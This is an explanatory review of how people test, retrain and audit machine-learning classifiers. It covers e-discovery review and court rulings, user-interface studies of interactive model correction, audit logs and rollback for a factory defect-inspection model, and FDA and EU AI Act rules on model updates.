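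A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without being told which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it. The check isn't independent, because the party that did the review chooses this lawyer, who may have taken part in the review. The opponent receives a table of the lawyer's decisions and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that the review had missed, except confidential ones. The order doesn't require the party to hand over the documents that the lawyer called irrelevant, so an overly narrow idea of relevance could go unnoticed.

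The order sets no fixed pass mark. It describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat others. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can appeal to the judge. Reviews done entirely by hand go through almost the same check.

Lawyers still disagree about how much an opponent should see. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote a guide to the case law that calls disclosing training and validation sets one of the most contentious issues in the field.

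### Testing until a sample passes

If a review fails the Broiler Chicken check, the lawyers continue reviewing and may have to repeat the check. Lewis and colleagues object to a more mechanical version that many lawyers use, which is to test a sample of the unread documents, add it to the training data if it fails, and repeat until a sample passes. As with repeated tries at a release test, this process tends to end when a sample passes by luck.

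If a review passes when a sample of 500 unread documents contains nothing relevant, and the elusion rate (the share of unread documents that are relevant) stays at 0.5%, the review has about a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Courts have penalised parties that failed to meet their stated targets.

Lewis and colleagues propose fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the review, someone reads randomly chosen documents until they have collected, say, 50 relevant ones. Different people then carry out the review and stop once they have found a set number of those 50. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, they must find 45, or 90% of the set. With 457 known relevant documents, they must find 380, or only 83%. The larger set takes longer to collect but often reduces the total work, because the review can stop sooner. The rule needs a fixed collection that people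 work through in order, so it would not suit a production line.

### Review by language models

With a language model, lawyers can describe in a prompt what is relevant instead of marking training documents. The Redgrave study compared one such tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with the same company's older active-learning software and a 24-person review team. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the language model found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%. But only 29% of the documents the language model selected were relevant, compared with 39% of the team's.

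Cormack and Grossman argue that the comparison was unfair because the contract lawyers had filtered the older software's selection but not the language model's. When both selections were filtered this way, recall was 64% for the older software and 60% for the language model. When neither was, recall was 97% and 88%, respectively. The 97% is less impressive because the older software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A method that Cormack and Grossman published in 2016, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' marks, did about as well as the language model.

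They have an interest in their own method, and the study covers one legal matter and one set of prompts, so it doesn't settle which technology is better. But it gives reason to doubt the headline gap of 24 points.

In 2026, courts took up the question of whether a language model may decide which documents are relevant. Early that year, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) stated that no authority had yet declared this reasonable. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which followed, LinkedIn used aiR to make the final decision on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples.

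The plaintiffs didn't contest that arrangement, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. They asked for elusion estimates and error rates, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. An opponent would have difficulty identifying one, since only LinkedIn holds the documents needed to measure elusion.

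The next day, another judge in the same district was more willing to examine how lawyers had trained a classifier. In *FTC v. Uber*, the Federal Trade Commission suspected Uber's lawyers of marking too few documents as relevant during training. Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its lawyers had marked irrelevant in the first training set, and said that the court could order retraining if they showed a problem. With eleven days left before the deadline, the judge refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). The 300 documents let the FTC check whether Uber's lawyers had defined relevance too narrowly, a problem that could go unnoticed under the Broiler Chicken order.

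In the Cerebras case, the parties agreed to disclose every prompt and to show any later change within three business days. English courts have been more cautious about letting AI make the final decision. According to ComplexDiscovery, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review in December 2025, and accepted it where it supports human reviewers under rigorous checks.

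### Doing without an opponent

A factory could do most of the Broiler Chicken check on its own. It could mix confirmed defects with parts the inspector cleared at the recheck station and parts the model passed, then have a second inspector judge them without knowing which group each part came from. This would measure both the first inspector's mistakes and the model's.

However, it would need a larger sample than the lawyers use. A sample of 2,000 passed parts would contain only about four defects, and finding four would be compatible with a sensitivity from 79% to 97%.

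The lawyers' recall target of 70% to 80% should not be used outside court. Courts accept it partly because a missed email often repeats another, whereas every leaking part a factory misses can do damage. Lawyers who fail the check can also go back to the discarded documents, but a factory may already have shipped the parts. A hospital could ask a clinician to review patients' charts without seeing whether there had been an alert, at least where staff had not acted on one.

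The pressure to look for mistakes is harder to reproduce in the factory. The Federal Trade Commission had a reason to distrust Uber's labels and could take its objections to a judge. The factory's inspector and production manager both benefit from a shorter recheck queue, so the customer is the closest equivalent to an opposing party.

A supply contract could let the customer examine 300 random photographs of parts that the inspector had cleared at recheck. If the inspector had begun to accept short scratches while the model still flagged 90% of them, about 50 of the photographs would show a short scratch, and the customer would be very unlikely to miss them. Patients can't check a hospital's labels, so the hospital would need a reviewer whose workload doesn't depend on the number of alerts. In either case, the right to see a sample should be settled before anyone suspects a problem, because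 the plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case needed evidence of a deficiency to get the figures that might have revealed one.

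## What interface experiments show

A nurse or inspector who retrains a model alone has no opposing party looking for mistakes, so most warnings have to come from the interface. Researchers have tested many interfaces meant to help, with some studies measuring whether people ended up with a better model and others whether they understood the system, found it easy to use or felt confident in the result. An interface can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Structured labelling, for example, made people's labels more consistent, but this doesn't show that the labels were correct.

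### Explaining the data and the model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees with experience of diabetes care, and 63 of them were under 30. The model was trained on a public data set of 768 patients, which contained an abnormal number of zeros and some extreme values. The model's initial accuracy on test data was 80%.

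Participants changed the training data but not the labels. On the manual screen, they could drop a measurement, such as blood pressure, or exclude patients outside certain limits, such as those over 80. On the automated screen, they chose faults, such as outliers, from a list, and the software corrected them. Either way, the software retrained the model and displayed its new test accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three dashboards. One explained the data, showing how each measurement was distributed and how good the data were overall. Another explained the model, showing its main decision rules and most influential measurements. The third showed both:

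| | Data explanations | Model explanations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Participants who raised accuracy | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Share of manual attempts that raised it | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Share of automated attempts that raised it | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Of the 18 people whose dashboard showed both kinds of explanation, 16 raised the model's accuracy, and the group's final scores were significantly higher than those of either other group. They also found the task more demanding. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

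Two of the percentages don't match the reported group sizes. No whole number of people out of 25 makes 59.25%, and none out of 27 makes 40%. But 16 out of 27 is 59.26% and 10 out of 25 is 40%, so the paper probably swapped the group sizes somewhere. Either way, the group with both explanations did better.

A bigger problem is that participants could retrain as often as time allowed, see the test accuracy after each attempt, and keep the best version. The researchers even asked them to switch back to their best version before finishing. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance (the lowest share in the table) of raising the score, five attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. The researchers reported the accuracy shown on screen and did not do a final check on patients held back until the end, so the reported accuracy probably overstates the gains.

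Retrying doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups, because all three could do it. People with both explanations also clicked less on the manual screen than the others. Dropouts might explain part of the difference, though. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who had not completed the tasks or answered every question. If the three groups started at about the same size, the one with both explanations lost about 13 people, compared with about six and four in the other two. Some people who would have done badly may have quit because their dashboard was more demanding. If all 13 had stayed and failed, that group's success rate would have been about 52%.

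The researchers also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard. Sixteen of them found explanations of the model insufficient on their own, including one who said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Another trusted the system more after removing the extreme values. Removing them made the data look tidier, but that is not evidence that the model would do better on the next patient with an extreme value.

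Six of the ten interviewees who saw only model explanations worried that a wrong manual change could make predictions worse. Four of the 30 interviewees asked for some form of group decision or peer approval. One suggested that individuals propose changes and a responsible group of nurses and doctors try them out before accepting or declining them. Three asked for a change history and a way to undo changes. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend both features but did not test either.

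*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) directly compared manual with automated changes in a follow-up experiment with 74 healthcare experts. Manual control significantly improved the model without reducing trust or understanding. This fits the table above, where manual attempts succeeded more often on every dashboard. A similar result is plausible in a factory, where a button that removes outliers could delete the only photographs of a rare defect. An inspector choosing photographs by hand would be more likely to keep them.

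### Correcting the reason for an answer

A label gives the model the right answer but not the reason for it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer who moves a colleague's message about hockey to her sports folder. She moves it because it is about hockey, but the software may learn to put the colleague's messages there.

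Their remedy, explanatory debugging, has the software display its reasons for each prediction so that the user can correct them. They built a prototype called EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into topics such as hockey and baseball. It uses a simple model that compares how common each word is in the two folders. A word *w* that appears *f* times in a message changes the odds in favour of hockey by this factor:

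$$\left(\frac{\Pr(w\mid\text{hockey})}{\Pr(w\mid\text{baseball})}\right)^{f}$$

Suppose "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, makes up 1% of the words in the hockey folder and 0.1% of those in the baseball folder. Each time it appears in a message, it multiplies the odds that the message belongs in the hockey folder by ten, so two appearances multiply them by a hundred. EluciDebug displays the words with the largest effect in the largest type. A user who thinks a word should count for more or less can change its importance directly, instead of labelling dozens of messages in the hope that the model learns the correction.

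Participants who used EluciDebug understood the system 52% better than those who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. However, correcting mistakes with less effort doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Wu and colleagues, whose participants also edited a text classifier word by word, found no reliable improvement. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since most people know which words relate to hockey, but it is much harder to guess which words predict a favourable film review.

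Kulesza and colleagues recognise that users can make predictions worse, so they want every correction to be easy to reverse. They also want explanations to be truthful and reasonably complete without overwhelming people, which is achievable with a model that counts words. They leave open whether the method would suit other kinds of model, such as one that classifies photographs, which an inspector cannot correct word by word.

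*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets users describe an image classifier's mistakes in words. It shows the user images from one class, with the correctly classified ones on one side and the misclassified ones on the other. The user looks for a difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have". For a bird classifier that relies on the background, the answer might be "forest".

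A second model, which scores how well a phrase fits an image, then divides the training images of that class into those that match the phrase and those that do not. Ordinary training reduces the average penalty over all examples, but Clarify reduces whichever of these two averages is larger:

$$\max\big(L_{\text{match}},\,L_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Suppose the average penalty is 0.05 for 950 waterbirds on water and 0.90 for 50 waterbirds in forests. The overall average is only about 0.09, which looks fine. The larger of the two group averages is 0.90, so retraining has to concentrate on the 50 birds in forests.

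Lee and colleagues tried this with 26 non-experts, who spent 2.7 minutes on average on each of two data sets. One contained land and water birds against different backgrounds, and the other contained portraits that the model had to sort by whether the person was blond. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and in the group on which the model did worst:

| | Birds, worst group | Birds, overall | Portraits, worst group | Portraits, overall |
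|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Non-experts' descriptions | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |

On the portraits, the descriptions helped a great deal and had little downside, though balancing the classes, which needs no descriptions, achieved more than half of the gain. On the birds, accuracy in the worst group rose by about six points, but overall accuracy fell by about 12, so the model made four times as many mistakes. That trade-off might be acceptable if the rare group matters enough, but someone who looked only at the problem they had described would not notice the drop in overall accuracy.

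These figures also include only each participant's best phrase, which the researchers found by retraining with the phrases and comparing the worst-group results. Users see a score for how well a phrase separates right answers from wrong ones, but the highest-scoring phrase did not always work best. An operator choosing by that score would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

Retraining does not always lower overall accuracy much. The researchers used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large public collection of images, and described 31 weaknesses in the model, such as recognising sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

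At the factory, an inspector could type "bright reflections" instead of collecting 60 photographs of shiny parts. This would work only if the second model could pick out the right photographs, and a general-purpose model may not be able to tell a hairline crack from a tool mark. Clarify shows users which images match their phrase, so the inspector could at least check the matches before retraining.

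### Helping people find the failures

In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied which cases a tool should show someone who has little time to test a model. They designed their methods for people who might judge fewer than ten cases. They cite the explanation that people keep skipping careful testing because doing so saves time and because, when they happen to notice an error, they conclude that their informal checks work.

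The user in these experiments could mark an answer right or wrong, and the measure of success was the number of failures found. The best methods chose sets of five to 25 cases in which 80% of the model's answers were wrong, even when the model was right 80% of the time overall. A set of 20 cases would then contain 16 failures, compared with an average of four in a random selection. Real users also found failures more effectively with these methods than by choosing cases themselves.

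A simple way to choose cases for an expert to check is to take those on which the model is least confident. This can't find what Groce and colleagues call surprise failures, in which the model is confident but wrong, such as the porous part that active learning would never send to the inspector. Two of their methods found such failures.

The methods resemble active learning, but they are meant to show the user where the current model fails, while active learning selects cases that should improve the next one. Neither approach gives a fair estimate of the error rate. Groce and colleagues also counted every failure as equally serious, but missed defects matter far more to the factory than false alarms.

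Groce and colleagues report that the best methods improved on random testing at least threefold. If a threefold improvement carried over to the parts that the factory's model passes, the inspector would find one missed defect in about 159 checks instead of 476. That would help a lot, but the checks would still take a long morning. The inspector would also have to select new cases after each retraining, because Groce and colleagues treat a retrained model as a new program and assume nothing about how it will do on the old tests.

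*Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes* reports an earlier experiment with the same interface. In ten minutes, users tested a program's sorting of 117 messages on average, and the system extended their judgements to cover 623 of 1,448 messages. An extended judgement is a prediction that a similar message would get the same verdict, so a factory should not record a part as inspected on that basis.

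People who train models also judge them on qualities that an accuracy score doesn't measure. In 2011, Rebecca Fiebrink and colleagues studied people, including musicians, who were training models to recognise gestures. These users could look at cross-validation scores, which measure how a model performs on training examples held back in turn. They could also make a gesture and see the result immediately. Besides accuracy, they considered how serious different mistakes were, and some valued unexpected results. They learned from testing which examples to add, and sometimes changed what they wanted the model to do.

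This way of working is excellent for a musician, who hears every result and is the only person who has to like it. An inspector can also learn by trying out difficult parts, but if they adjust the goal to suit what the model does well, they may be changing a standard that is the customer's to set.

*Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that shows how much people can do when they see the result immediately. Twenty-two pairs of players guided an AI agent that balanced a pole on a moving cart. They received no explanation of the system and did not retrain the agent, but guided it by moving and resizing two circles on a screen. Within 30 minutes, 14 pairs performed well. The players had very clear feedback because they could see the pole fall, and few retrained models give feedback that clear.

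### Trust after giving feedback

The consultants interviewed by Yang and colleagues said that clients who helped build a model trusted it more. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite in a controlled experiment. Participants checked a system that detected objects in images, and some also corrected its mistakes. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy improved.

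The researchers returned to the question in July 2026 with *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, which reports three experiments in which the system's accuracy was fixed at 80%. Participants who were supposedly improving the system waited 45 seconds between rounds while it appeared to update, but nothing they did changed it.

In the first experiment, people checked whether the system had found the human faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes around faces. In the other two experiments, people checked whether the system had correctly identified passages as coming from history or computer-science textbooks. Some also edited the list of words that had most influenced the system's answer.

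| | Faces | Text, same order for everyone | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| Actual accuracy | 80% throughout | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |
| Perceived accuracy over three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Significant effect of feedback type on trust | No | No | No |

The evidence that feedback lowers trust is weaker than the abstract of the 2026 paper suggests. The abstract repeats that conclusion for tasks with an objectively right answer, but the experiment with faces found no significant effect on trust and a borderline effect on perceived accuracy (p = 0.050). People who redrew boxes did believe more strongly that the system had got worse. The experiment also reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

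Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious errors makes people remember them, while choosing important words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible but untested. The two tasks also differed in other ways, and even in the text task, only the choice of words was a matter of opinion, since each passage came from one of two kinds of textbook and so had a correct label. Perceived accuracy also rose among people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the system was changing, so a sense of having taught it can't fully explain the rise.

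The most useful finding for an operator is that people saw trends in systems that had not changed. They thought the system was getting worse in the experiment with faces and better in the experiments with text. An inspector who says the model has improved since the last retraining may be right, but that impression is no substitute for testing both versions on the same photographs.

### Recent tools for beginners

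Test-driven machine teaching, the proposal that operators choose test cases before training, existed only as a design for years. Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, describe what they believe is the first working tool based on it. A language model asks users about their data, helps them write examples with the expected answers, and turns these into a specification for software that trains a model. The user then sees the trained model's answers next to the expected ones.

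Sixteen people tried the tool, 13 of whom had little or no programming experience. Before using it, none of them could name a suitable measure of success for their task. The median time from uploading data to a first model was under ten minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in doing machine-learning tasks with the tool on their own at a median of 6 out of 7.

The models varied much more than that rating suggests. All four people who classified iris flowers, a standard beginner's exercise, got a perfect score. The models that predicted students' grades were right only 39% of the time on average, excluding one participant whose model predicted an exam score instead. The low accuracy could come from poor work by the participants or from data that didn't allow much better predictions, and a confident user would need to know which.

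The test cases were unlikely to reveal it. The tool required at least two, and very few participants wrote more. A model that is right 39% of the time would get both right about 15% of the time. Some participants also mistook the test cases for training data and worried that they had supplied too few. A factory version could require a test case for each defect type and each supplier before enabling the retrain button.

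Corrections were also easy to make but only partly effective in a system that learns shared physical activities from demonstrations with spoken commentary. According to *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 18 of 20 users found it easy to correct what the system had learned. Their feedback made the resulting programs 16.68% more complete, a statistically significant gain. Correctness rose by 6.87%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Users seem to have been better at adding missing steps than at fixing wrong ones, though most had time for only one round of corrections, and more rounds might have helped.

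*TractorBeam* (Gururaja, Martelaro and Strubell, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets professionals mark passages in a document, name the categories and have a language model highlight similar passages. Users correct the model by marking its highlights as good or bad examples, which changes its instructions but not its weights. The tool logs each change to the categories, links each run to the version that produced it, and lets users return to an earlier version. Users can't yet compare two versions directly, and the researchers deliberately left out any measure of accuracy.

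The researchers argue that accuracy figures are an unreliable guide to whether highlights are useful, and that collecting them would waste readers' time. This is reasonable when someone will read the document anyway, because a missed passage is still on the page. In the factory, nobody inspects most of the parts that the model passes, so a version history without measurements would let the inspector restore an earlier version of the model but wouldn't help them decide when to do so.

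Thirteen professionals, including materials scientists, journalists and a lawyer, tried TractorBeam in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Five agreed to keep using it for a two-week diary study, and three completed it. That is a small group, but they used the tool over a far longer period than the 15 minutes in EXMOS or the few minutes in Clarify. Such short experiments can show whether an interface helps with a first correction, but an operator's standards and habits may change considerably by the tenth retraining.

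## Change records, rollback and legal responsibility

By the tenth retraining, the inspector may not remember why a label was changed early on. An audit log records who changed which data, labels or settings, when, and which model version resulted. The factory needs this log most after a bad update, when someone has to find the cause, restore an earlier version and establish who was responsible for the release.

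### What the log should hold

To trace a bad update, an engineer works backwards from a part that the model wrongly passed to the labels that led the model to pass it. Each step depends on a different record:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision on a part | Part number, photograph, model version, score, flagged or passed |
| Label | Author, date and time, new value, previous value, whether the model suggested it |
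| Training run | Exact set of photographs and labels, starting model, software version, settings |
| Model version | Saved weights, threshold, dates in use, production lines |
| Test | Version of the test set, results of both models for each kind of defect, failed attempts |
| Release | Name of the approver, stated reason, known losses |

A label's previous value is easy to leave out of a change record, but without it, a label that someone changed yesterday looks the same as one that hasn't changed for years. The saved weights are also essential, because retraining on the same data may not reproduce them.

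### Tracing the missed cracks

Suppose harmless tool marks cause about 100 of the factory's 294 false alarms a day. The inspector finds 40 photographs of tool marks labelled "defective" in the training set and relabels them "sound". The software suggests the same change for 140 similar photographs, 50 of which show hairline cracks, and the inspector accepts all 140 changes at once.

The inspector retrains the model, replacing version 14 with version 15, and false alarms fall to 194 a day. Version 15 catches 28 of the 40 parts a day that have hairline cracks, down from 36 with version 14.

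After 15 working days, a customer reports a leaking part. An engineer looks up the part's number and finds that version 15 scored it 0.41, below the threshold of 0.50. Version 14 scores the same photograph 0.72. One part could be a fluke, so the engineer runs a whole day's photographs through both versions. Version 14 flags 108 parts that version 15 passed, and eight of them have cracks.

The two training runs used the same photographs, but 180 of the labels differ. All 180 changed from "defective" to "sound" on one afternoon, under one inspector's name, with the reason "tool marks". The log lists 140 of them as suggestions that the inspector accepted in one batch. The engineer opens those first and finds cracks that had been dismissed as tool marks.

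The other records show why nobody stopped the update. Sensitivity on the test set fell from 90% to 86%, and the factory compared only this measured loss of four points with its five-point margin. Nobody calculated sensitivity for hairline cracks alone, which would have shown a fall from 90% to about 70%. The inspector who made the update also approved it.

If the software had overwritten the old labels, the engineer would have had to search all 20,000 training photographs instead of 180.

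### Mistakes that look normal in the log

The gradual change in how the inspector labelled short scratches would be much harder to trace. The log would record it over several months as separate entries, each with an author, a time and a reason such as "harmless scratch", and no entry would look odd beside the one before it. Only something outside the log, such as the frozen reference items, could reveal the change.

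A log also makes it hard to notice what is missing. It would list the 60 shiny parts that the inspector added after the change of supplier, but it would not draw attention to the lack of shiny parts with defects. It can record that the inspector accepted a suggestion after two seconds, but not whether the inspector looked at the photograph. If people must give a reason for each change, they may soon type only "update", which does not explain the change.

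There is little evidence that people read such logs or find faults sooner because of them. Users ask for change histories, and tools such as TractorBeam provide them, but that doesn't show that the histories help anyone diagnose a bad update. Lamaakal's experiments come closer to showing this, since records linking stored data to rules made updates much faster. But those experiments started with the changed rule already identified, whereas the factory's engineer has to find out what changed.

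Hospitals have long kept audit logs of who opened which patient's record, largely to detect improper access. Finding out why a model got worse is much harder than finding out who opened a file. Researchers could test directly whether logs help by planting a batch of wrong labels and timing how long people take to find it with and without a log. Until someone does this, the case for detailed logs rests mainly on reasoning like that in the example. The case is still fairly strong, because a factory can't recreate the records afterwards.

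### Going back to version 14

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. To do this, the factory needs the old threshold as well as the old weights. Suppose version 15 used a threshold of 0.35 because its scores ran lower. Restoring version 14 without restoring its threshold of 0.50 would create an untested combination, which would also flag every part that version 14 scored between 0.35 and 0.50. The factory also needs the software that prepared the photographs for version 14, since a change in cropping or brightness can alter the scores.

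The old model may no longer suit the parts, either. If the factory introduced a new product after the update, version 14 was not trained on it. The engineer should test version 14 on recent labelled photographs before relying on it, and may need to have the new product inspected by hand.

The wrong labels remain after a rollback. The 50 cracked parts still have the label "sound", so the next retraining would probably bring the fault back. The engineer could restore all 180 previous labels, but 130 of the changes were correct, and undoing those would bring back the false alarms. This is another reason to record each label change separately.

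Version 15 may also have added wrong labels of its own. If the software records passed parts as sound when nobody has checked them, missing 12 hairline cracks a day for 15 days would have put the wrong label on 180 cracked parts, compared with 60 under version 14. The factory should mark every unchecked label from that period as unverified and keep it out of training until someone has inspected the part or its photograph.

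In those 15 days, version 15 passed about 1,620 parts that version 14 would have flagged, and about 120 of them have cracks. With a record of each decision, the factory can list the numbers of all the parts version 14 would have flagged, inspect those still in the warehouse and warn the customers who received the rest.

Sometimes an old version should not be restored. Microsoft tells Copilot Tuning customers that they must retrain a model if someone whose data it was trained on makes a valid deletion request under data protection law. Rolling back to a version from before the request would restore a model trained on that person's data. The log should therefore show which versions must not be used again.

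Changing one model can also affect another that uses its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one model estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold on the ward. If the manufacturer recalibrates the first model, the second may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A rollback could have the same effect, so the log should list the systems that use each model's output.

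### Medical devices in the United States

Responsibility for a bad update depends on the country, the kind of system and sometimes what the vendor planned before selling it. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for manufacturers that submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

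The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what such a plan should contain for AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Manufacturers must comply with the underlying law, but the guidance itself is not binding.

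One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms and put the new version into use, provided its sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original. In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan covered neither the claim nor a way to test it.

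Several of the FDA's recommendations address problems that an operator would face. The manufacturer should compare a new version with both the original and the latest one, which limits the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. It should keep test data away from the people developing the model and explain how it will prevent repeated tests from revealing too much about that data. If the manufacturer can't resolve the reasons an update failed, it should record the failure and not release the update. The FDA asks the manufacturer only to consider rollback, and whether to rerun earlier patients' data and tell users about important differences.

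The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital can't use it to authorise its own retraining. The FDA allows versions to differ between hospitals if the plan explains which local conditions justify the difference. The FDA also mentions hospital technicians installing the manufacturer's updates, which is very different from deciding what the model should learn. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary of the 2025 version of the guidance, confirms that plans can still include local changes within the device's intended use.

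A manufacturer could probably give nurses a retrain button under such a plan. The nurses would supply labels, and the manufacturer's software would check them, retrain the model, run the agreed tests and block any update that failed. The plan would have to specify how many clinicians decide the correct label, what qualifications they need and how they settle disagreements.

Choosing test data would be difficult. The FDA generally wants test data to come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, but a nurse adapting a model to one ward mainly needs to know how it performs on that ward. A manufacturer could test the model at other sites to check that it still works there, and on the ward to check that the local change helped.

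If a hospital retrains the device outside the plan, it loses the plan's protection. The FDA expects a new application for most significant changes that depart from a plan, and can take legal action if someone distributes a device in breach of one. The guidance is about manufacturers and does not cover how the agency would treat a hospital that changed a device only for its own patients.

### The EU AI Act

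The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A hospital that buys a model is normally a deployer. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many medical devices and systems that screen job applicants, and most of those duties fall on the provider.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, including events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. These logs mainly record how the system operates and don't have to include the previous value of every label, so a hospital could meet the logging duty and still be unable to trace a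 batch of wrong labels. Six months may also be too short when a fault is discovered late.

Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must design it to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any remaining loop with suitable countermeasures. This clearly applies to a system that learns continuously from its own use. It is less clear whether it applies to one that changes only when an operator starts retraining, although feedback can contaminate that system just as badly.

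Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

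Changes planned in advance are an exception, much as in the United States. A change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider described and assessed it beforehand and performance stays within the assessed limits. The vendor therefore has some control over how freely its customers can retrain. A broad assessment requires more work from the vendor at the start, while a narrow one may leave each customer to deal with changes the vendor did not foresee.

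CERRE uses the example of a retailer's personnel department to show how unclear it is what counts as a substantial modification. The department has bought a high-risk system that ranks job applicants. If it starts using the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the model periodically on the latest 12 months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, it is unclear whether that counts, even though this is the most ordinary kind of retraining.

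The same uncertainty applies if the department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. This changes who gets interviews without changing any training data or code. The factory's threshold works in the same way, so a log should record threshold changes as carefully as model changes.

Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. According to CERRE, a think tank, these were still in preparation in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software does. Its paper had support or input from corporate members including Microsoft, which sells retraining tools, but that is no reason to reject the examples.

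An operator can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a tool for ranking CVs on a general-purpose language model. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the underlying model. An employee who tuned an office assistant to rank CVs could make their employer the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

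None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first deadline. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
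| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the duties on logs and feedback loops and the rule that makes a deployer the provider. Cooley also gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, which could matter to a public hospital.

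Systems on the market before the relevant date can largely avoid the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Cooley warns that a significant change after that date makes the changed system subject to all of the duties. It is uncertain whether retraining on new data changes the design, so a hospital with an older system should ask the vendor before retraining it.

The factory's camera is probably not high-risk. Under the new EU regulation, a safety function means preventing or reducing risks to people's health and safety or to property, which excludes quality control unrelated to safety. A camera that rejects parts for their appearance clearly has no safety function. The answer is less clear if leaking parts could injure someone. Even then, according to Cooley, the Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and left it to separate machinery legislation.

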